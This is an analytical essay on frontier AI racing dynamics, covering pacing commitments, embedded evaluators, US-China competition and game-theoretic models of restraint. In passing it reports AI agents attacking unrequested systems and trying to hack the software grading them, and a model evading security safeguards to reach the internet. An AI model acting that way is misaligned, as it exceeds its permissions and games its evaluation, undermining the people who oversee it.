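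The case for invoking the clause may be getting stronger. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But three months earlier, OpenAI had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not repeat the clause or withdraw it. Euronews (2026) reported the omission and took it to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is vaguer than the old promise and does not require anyone to stop competing, but it may be easier to act on because nobody would have to admit to being behind.

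### The race to the top

Anthropic's main response to the race is to change how its rivals behave while still competing with them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and describes one way it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When these candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

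In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a company down. The race to the top relies on precautions that make up some of the lost speed by attracting good staff or paying customers. Rivals then copy them out of self-interest, without needing trust or a treaty. That is an advantage over most ways of slowing a race, but relying on self-interest probably limits which precautions can spread. Applicants can easily see and admire a published risk report, and a rival can produce one without much delay. But if a company leaves a finished model unused for three months, each rival that doesn't do the same gains three months on it.

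The evidence is also anecdotal. Amodei does not say what X was or how many companies adopted it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise X to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which would be the champion strategy in its simplest form. But he admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others up with more force, while "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

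Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, and that it thereby encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade, because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate in his view and a company could have the same kind of influence from second place. A defender could reply that a company that fell far behind would lose recruits and governments' attention. That is a good reason to stay close to the front, but a weaker reason to try to lead.

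### Three steps

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that setting an example was not enough. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted every company, including his own, to act as if the incident had happened to it.

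He therefore proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support for legal reasons, and chatbot subscribers have already brought an antitrust lawsuit over the companies' public support for slowing down.
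3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows, while keeping export controls on China.

The steps need not happen in that order. A champion can take only the first step by itself, and the other two are part of the coalitional strategy.

According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), Amodei published the essay on a Saturday, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Nvidia's chief executive had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in public takes little effort, so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is better evidence that the norm has spread. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as including a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It is hard to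 say how much of this was Anthropic's doing, because a government also backed the accord.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic took the first step in October 2026, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

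In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

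METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and who removed it, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's explanation is also hard to assess because, in a race, a company would hide the same facts whether it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers or to protect its lead.

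Gyges (2026) had already answered no in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR itself disclosed the ties and said that it shares a research centre with some AI laboratory staff. The point about authority seems the most serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. In November he proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous models, which would largely meet this objection if Congress passed it.

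### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

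No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in model training. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had moved in recent months. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

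Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining run and continued its other research.

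The 14-day wait does more, as long as it applies to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress, because it interrupts the feedback loop in which better AI produces better AI research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under these waiting periods.

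| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
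| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Even the 60-day wait has a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

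Amodei hopes that pacing could gain "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

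Anthropic said it wanted the time to make a particular model safer, and six weeks of work on security and alignment could still do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the work has made the model safer. The estimates of delay do more to undermine the idea that one careful company can slow the whole field.

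### Does each new champion add a racer?

OpenAI became a new competitor to Google, and Anthropic became a competitor to both. In the 2013 model, founding a new company can backfire even if the company is careful and successful. Suppose a leader with a capability of 1.0 is 0.4 ahead of its only rival, and enmity is 0.8. The leader can maintain safety of 0.5. Worried researchers then found a company that reaches 1.1. Their lead over the developer they distrusted is only 0.1, so they can maintain safety of just 0.125, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. To make the race safer than it was before, they would have to get more than 0.4 ahead of the old leader.

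Amodei replies that Anthropic can reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it did not exist. The model leaves out how this would happen because it assumes that the resources needed to make AI safe are fixed. A company that finds a way to make AI safe with fewer resources, and publishes it, reduces what every company needs. For the total risk to fall, this benefit would have to outweigh the harm from the extra competition, and nobody has measured either.

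This objection is much stronger against founding another company than against supporting one that already exists. Anthropic's rivals would still exist if people stopped supporting Anthropic. Extra support lengthens the front-runner's lead if it goes to the front-runner, but shortens that lead if it goes to a company just behind. Because the leading companies are only months apart, supporters may not know which effect their help will have.

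### Judging intentions from outside

In 2018 OpenAI's credentials were about as good as any that someone looking for a trustworthy champion could find. It was a non-profit, it had declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and it had promised to step aside. It later capped investors' returns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit company. The restructuring also ended the cap. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, OpenAI has also closed most of its safety teams.

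OpenAI's supporters had no way to hold it to its original aims. Even the non-profit's board, which had the formal power to dismiss Altman, rehired him within a week of doing so, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left.

OpenAI has not necessarily become reckless. It delayed its own training in September, and on the same day as Amodei's second essay, its leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But its history shows that founding documents are poor evidence of what a company will do eight years later. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Evaluators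 could help tell these cases apart if they had enough access and were free to publish their findings.

### Success and commercial pressure

A careful company needs money to stay at the front, and investors expect something in return. Little more than a year after OpenAI promised to step aside, Microsoft's power to block mergers limited that promise. Anthropic now has far more investors to satisfy. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

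So far, investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for caution. The company announced its delay 11 days after the listing, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors may have liked the prospect of regulation, or concluded that a six-week delay would do the company little harm. One morning's trading does not show how they would react if Anthropic gave up first place for a year.

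*Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei thinks the law should make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, has committed to waiting 14 days, as an experiment that it may extend. The difference gives a rough idea of how much that pressure matters.

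## Backing the United States to win against China

Some people back a country instead of a company. Most of them want the United States to win the race, alone or with its allies, and the rival they worry about is China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for backing the United States in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Four months later Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, updated the case in *2028*, which contrasts a future in which America is far ahead with one in which China has nearly caught up.

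### What the case assumes

One assumption behind this strategy is that a lead in AI could give one side power over the other. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks this progress would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

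Anthropic makes a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner. It dislikes the word "race" because there may be no finish line, and describes a continuing contest to build the best models, use them at home and sell them abroad while staying politically stable. Coming second in such a contest is unpleasant but not fatal, so countries have less reason to take large risks to come first. But Amodei is closer to Aschenbrenner in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that if one country's military had powerful AI and no other country did, the result would be like a war between humans and mice.

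The second assumption is that it matters a great deal who wins. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit, and Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with an obedient robot army might never fall. Aschenbrenner favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are correct, and democracies can notice and fix their mistakes.

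Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is real, but a laboratory could close it within one or two model releases, whereas changing a political system would take much longer.

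Third, a lead is supposed to give the United States more time for safety. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner expects it to rush through the intelligence explosion. With two years, it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months or giving much of its computing power to alignment research. This agrees with the 2013 race model, as long as the longer lead doesn't also raise enmity.

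Finally, the case assumes that nobody can trust a deal made before the race is won. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret programme to build more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, the first to cheat would have dominated the other. He thinks a deal on AI would resemble complete disarmament, since a few months' lead might be decisive.

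He would therefore bargain only once America was clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Amodei's entente would end similarly. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer of benefits to any country that supported it, until its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. In January 2026 Amodei was still sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thought an agreement on biological weapons might be possible. By the autumn he had become more open to agreements with authoritarian governments.

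A bargain after victory has its own trust problem, because China would have to believe a promise of non-interference that nobody could any longer force the United States to keep. The United States would also be making the offer just when China had the most reason to attack, and Aschenbrenner says one reason to make it is to avoid a last-ditch attack.

### Chips and secrets

Export controls are the most important tool in Anthropic's version of the strategy. The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to this technology the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

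Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's. But Anthropic estimates that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead of China's.

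Anthropic argues that smuggling, rented chips and copying help China keep up. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can train models in foreign data centres. They also use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, and Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. Anthropic thinks America and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped all this.

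Aschenbrenner had different priorities in 2024. He called the export controls "a huge deal", but thought China could probably make good enough chips anyway and would be better at building power stations. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought America's main advantage was its algorithms, and that China could easily steal them, along with the weights of finished models, unless the laboratories became far more secure. Anyone who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion without training a model themselves.

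A government can support domestic firms by giving them contracts, speeding up construction and helping them export. Aschenbrenner wants the biggest data centres built in America and thinks the laboratories have a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic wants the US government to promote American AI abroad before cheaper Chinese systems become established there.

### American policy since the AI Action Plan

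The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in the title. The plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The plan also promotes exports of American chips and models.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the *New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". The Brookings Institution replied in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*, pointing out that controls can damage other American interests, such as dominance of the world market.

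Much of the disagreement over selling chips to China comes from different views of how powerful AI will become and how soon. If AI is an important but ordinary technology, selling chips brings in money and may keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers. If superintelligence is a few years away, the same sales give China what it most lacks to build it. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

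The government has been stricter about copying. The White House published a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. But supporters of a national champion cannot count on the government to follow their plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists looser export controls among the ways events have departed from Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### Putting numbers on a race

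The forum post *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* turns these judgements into a calculation. It compares racing to unilateral restraint, in which the United States drops out and China builds transformative AI alone. It assigns a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a good outcome from a multinational consortium. The other numbers are the author's guesses.

| Who builds it | Risk of extinction | Value if all goes well | Expected value |
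|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Multinational consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The published result implies that America wins about 53% of the simulated races. A race is therefore worth 0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.64, or 0.75, slightly more than the 0.72 from restraint.

The 53% figure is too low for a country with a lead. The model was meant to put China a year behind, but it drew each country's arrival date separately from a range of several decades, so chance often decided the order. A reader suggested making China one year behind, give or take a year, and the author agreed this was better. With that change, the United States wins about 84% of the races. The table below shows the results recalculated for both figures.

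| Assumptions | Race, US wins 53% | Race, US wins 84% | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| The US is as reckless as China in a race (20% risk) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| China is more careful when alone (10% risk) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 60% risk in any race, 45% without one | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Any of these changes makes restraint better with the published odds of winning, but only the last one does with the longer American lead. That row roughly reflects the author's own beliefs; the author had chosen lower risks to suit a typical reader.

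The value of a Chinese victory matters even more. The author rated it highly partly because extinction would be much worse, and partly because the people running an American project might seize power themselves. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, which judges the question by people's welfare, also finds some common objections to the Chinese Communist Party less decisive in the long term than they seem. But if permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction, and a Chinese victory is worth only 0.1, then a race is worth 0.49 and restraint 0.09, and racing remains better even with the high risks in the last row. Someone who rates a Chinese victory at 0.1 and someone who rates it at 0.8 will probably never settle their argument by discussing alignment.

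The calculation leaves out war. If a war would be as bad as extinction, a 4% chance of the race starting one would cancel the race's advantage under the published assumptions. With the longer American lead, it would take a chance of about 12%.

It also treats a campaign for a multinational consortium as an alternative to racing, so China would build the AI alone if the campaign failed. On that assumption, the campaign needs about a 12% chance of success to be worthwhile, or 38% with the longer lead. One reader objected that America could keep racing until the others signed. Any chance of success would then justify the campaign, as long as racing didn't make agreement less likely. Another reader said the two countries may be in a prisoner's dilemma. If their governments reason alike, an argument that persuades one to race will probably persuade the other, so both should compare a race with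 mutual restraint.

### How a rival would respond

Katzke and Futerman think an American project approaching superintelligence would create a serious risk of war with China unless one of three things happened. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and America would not need to race either. America might keep its progress secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and America would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

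Better security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the technology and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman think China might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited too.

Those who back America have partly conceded this. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially, and sees a real chance that the race ends during a world war. His remedies are a long lead and the bargain described above. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That advantage might do so once America has it, but Katzke and Futerman worry about the months before. In Anthropic's milder picture the contest continues, which weakens both China's reason to attack and America's reason to race.

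*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that supporters of backing a champion have to show that trying for a decisive advantage is America's best bet even after its rivals react, perhaps with a competing project or a pre-emptive strike. It is not enough to show that America would be better off with superintelligence than without it.

Katzke and Futerman also fear that if America advances too fast for rivals to catch up, it will have too little time to make sure the AI stays under control. Aschenbrenner again answers that America could use part of its lead to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety research loses time during the race itself, before anyone has won. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Many safety tests are also useful only if somebody can stop development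 when a model fails them.

Supporters of this strategy have a harder time dismissing the risk to democracy at home, because protecting democracy is their main reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles in public would take time and openness, and a race reduces both.

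Amodei takes this danger seriously, ranking democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might abuse powerful AI. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, strengthen civil liberties law, and prevent a handful of people from commanding a drone army alone. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". These limits address the objection only if they are in force before the AI arrives, so anyone who backs America for the sake of democracy has good reason to demand them first.

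### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that whoever comes first in the race could dominate the others. Very advanced AI might easily defeat an opponent with today's systems but not one who is only slightly behind. In their illustration, which divides AI progress into levels, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A gap of 15 levels could be hard to open, because followers can copy what leaders have to discover. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged AI companies' security to be at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most determined attack by a well-resourced state. They add that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and that slow progress in robotics could delay making them. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap, but it would also make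 it more likely that nobody controlled the winning system.

Anthropic replies that an advantage in computing power compounds. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI that does research will strengthen this effect. That is plausible, but America has ten times as much computing power and its models have so far been only several months ahead. Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggling and distillation. Another possible explanation, based on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, is that catching up is easier than leading. Strict enforcement of the export controls would help show which explanation is better. Amodei adds that it would be reckless to rely on nuclear weapons to prevent domination, since surveillance and propaganda might let a country take over others without any clear moment to retaliate.

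Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in four payoff tables. Each row below gives the payoffs to one country at one stage of the argument.

| Stage | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' own view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

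They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the order matters. In the third row, racing is still the safer choice, because it does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Only the fourth row gives a country a reason to hold back. Doubts about domination therefore weaken the case for racing, but the case for restraint depends on gains from cooperation, which someone who distrusts China will not accept.

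With the numbers in the fourth row, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, the threshold is one in nine. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 4.5 in the fourth row, the threshold would rise to two in three. People who expect the winner to dominate would therefore want much better verification than people who don't.

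### Sabotage before the finish

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries should use the threat of attack to deter one another from building superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the idea, any project that came close to superintelligence would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical attacks on its data centres. Each country would know this and stop short. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutually assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. They think sabotage, or the threat of it, would be cheaper and more reliable for a threatened country than a huge investment in winning the race.

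If they are right, no champion can turn a lead into domination just by developing AI faster. This applies equally to a careful company, an alliance of democracies and the American government, because China would judge any project by what it could do to China. A lead would still be useful for safety until it provoked an attack. Beyond that point, the champion would have to make its data centres almost impossible to sabotage, or convince its rivals that they would be secure if it succeeded.

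Deterrence of this kind may not last. Algorithms improve without large data centres, and developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. Better security could also rule out quiet sabotage and leave only missiles, and a government might misjudge what a building contains and hit the wrong one. The threat would work only if everyone understood it, including a leader who didn't believe in superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

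A winner would also have to stop everyone else from building superintelligence later. According to a comment on *Contain and verify*, the conditions needed for winning would also support cooperation to head off the race. For example, a country able to detect every large AI project on Earth could also verify a treaty.

### What China is racing for

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese government recognized the importance of AGI, and advised Americans to plan as though it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence about its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. They add that many leading models had openly published weights and that researchers still moved between countries, which would be odd in a real race.

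Some of this evidence has since weakened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. It also said that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese army was buying AI to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

But an army can want AI-guided drones without wanting superintelligence, and Anthropic's own account of Chinese policy emphasises putting AI to use. Beijing's "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, and the government prioritises "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. On this evidence, China's companies are chasing the frontier while its government mainly wants AI to be widely used. An American sprint to superintelligence would not win the contest to deploy AI, and it could persuade the Chinese government to join the race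 to the frontier.

The Chinese government could quickly decide to race. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. Evidence that China is not racing now is a good reason to avoid provoking it, but does not justify assuming that it never will race.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

Deogin (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since if the United States raced, Chinese leaders would have reason to think they needed to race too. *China won't win the AI race* accepts that racing might be justified if coordination fails, but criticizes advocates of racing for showing too little regret about it and too little interest in finding a way out.

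AI companies also have money at stake. OpenAI has told the American government that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances against China. Anthropic's proposals would keep chips from its Chinese competitors, make it illegal for them to copy its models, and help American companies sell abroad. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

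Self-interest does not explain everything these companies do. In September 2025 Anthropic gave up customers by ceasing to serve any company with majority owners based in China. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has also asked for binding audits of frontier models, including its own, while describing AI as a strategic weapon. Commercial interests favour looser controls as well as tighter ones, since Nvidia profits from selling chips to China.

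The argument that America must win the race is most suspect when it is used to oppose safety rules. Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules would not make America lose, because its advantage in computing power is large and growing. If America can secure the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, it has time for the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require. A lead too short for those waits would also be too short to provide the safety that was a main reason for seeking it.

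## When rivals slow down without a shared project

A developer with a long lead can slow down a little and stay ahead, but one with a short lead can do so only if its rivals slow down too. Rivals might all slow down without merging or signing a treaty if each expects to lose more than it gains by speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about their profits would hold back in this way.

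### A race against a moving safety line

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety, which represents alignment research and society's preparations for AI, advances at a fixed rate between zero and full speed, which neither firm can increase.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety line. Once that firm is above the line, both firms face a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. This hazard may grow as that firm gets further above the line. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing AI stays dangerous until safety catches up.

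A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Its own capability matters more, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms ignore any harm a disaster does to other people. Their only reason to slow down is therefore the fear of losing their profits.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. What a firm does under the pacing strategy depends on where it stands:

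- Two level firms race up to the safety line and then advance at the speed of safety. If they are somewhat above the line, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead chooses when to stop and wait for its rival, which may be at once, later or never.

A leader that stops and waits gives up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but most people who back an American champion would refuse to let China catch up.

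### What pacing is worth to the firms

As a simplified example, suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety. Their discount rate is 0.10, so they value profits about 10% less for each year of waiting. If both go at full speed, each firm's profits grow by 6% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so if both keep pace with it, each firm's profits grow by 3% a year.

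A stream of profits that grows at a steady rate is worth this year's profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Joint pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3, times this year's profit. The hazard λ acts like an increase in the discount rate, so joint racing is worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.06) times this year's profit.

| Yearly hazard | Joint pacing | Joint racing |
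|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| 0.03 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

Pacing is worth more once the hazard passes 0.03, or about 3% a year. This threshold is not yet the condition for an equilibrium, because neither firm can choose the joint outcome alone. Each firm has to consider what its rival will do if it slows down.

### Low, middling and high risk

Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on two cutoffs. Let *g* be the speed of safety, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) (the 0.03 from the example) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α.

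The table applies these formulas to two versions of the example. In the mild rivalry, α is 0.09 and β is 0.03. In the fierce one, α is 0.26 and β is 0.20. Net growth is 0.06 in both.

| Yearly hazard | Mild rivalry | Fierce rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing only | Racing only |
| 3% to 4.5% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 4.5% to 13% | Pacing only | Racing or pacing |
| Above 13% | Pacing only | Pacing only |

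When the risk is low, pacing breaks down because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a mutual race. A firm that goes at full speed from the safety line determines how far above that line the most advanced AI gets, so it faces the same danger as in a mutual race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. Its rival can't deter it by threatening to race forever, because a mutual race is worth more to it than pacing.

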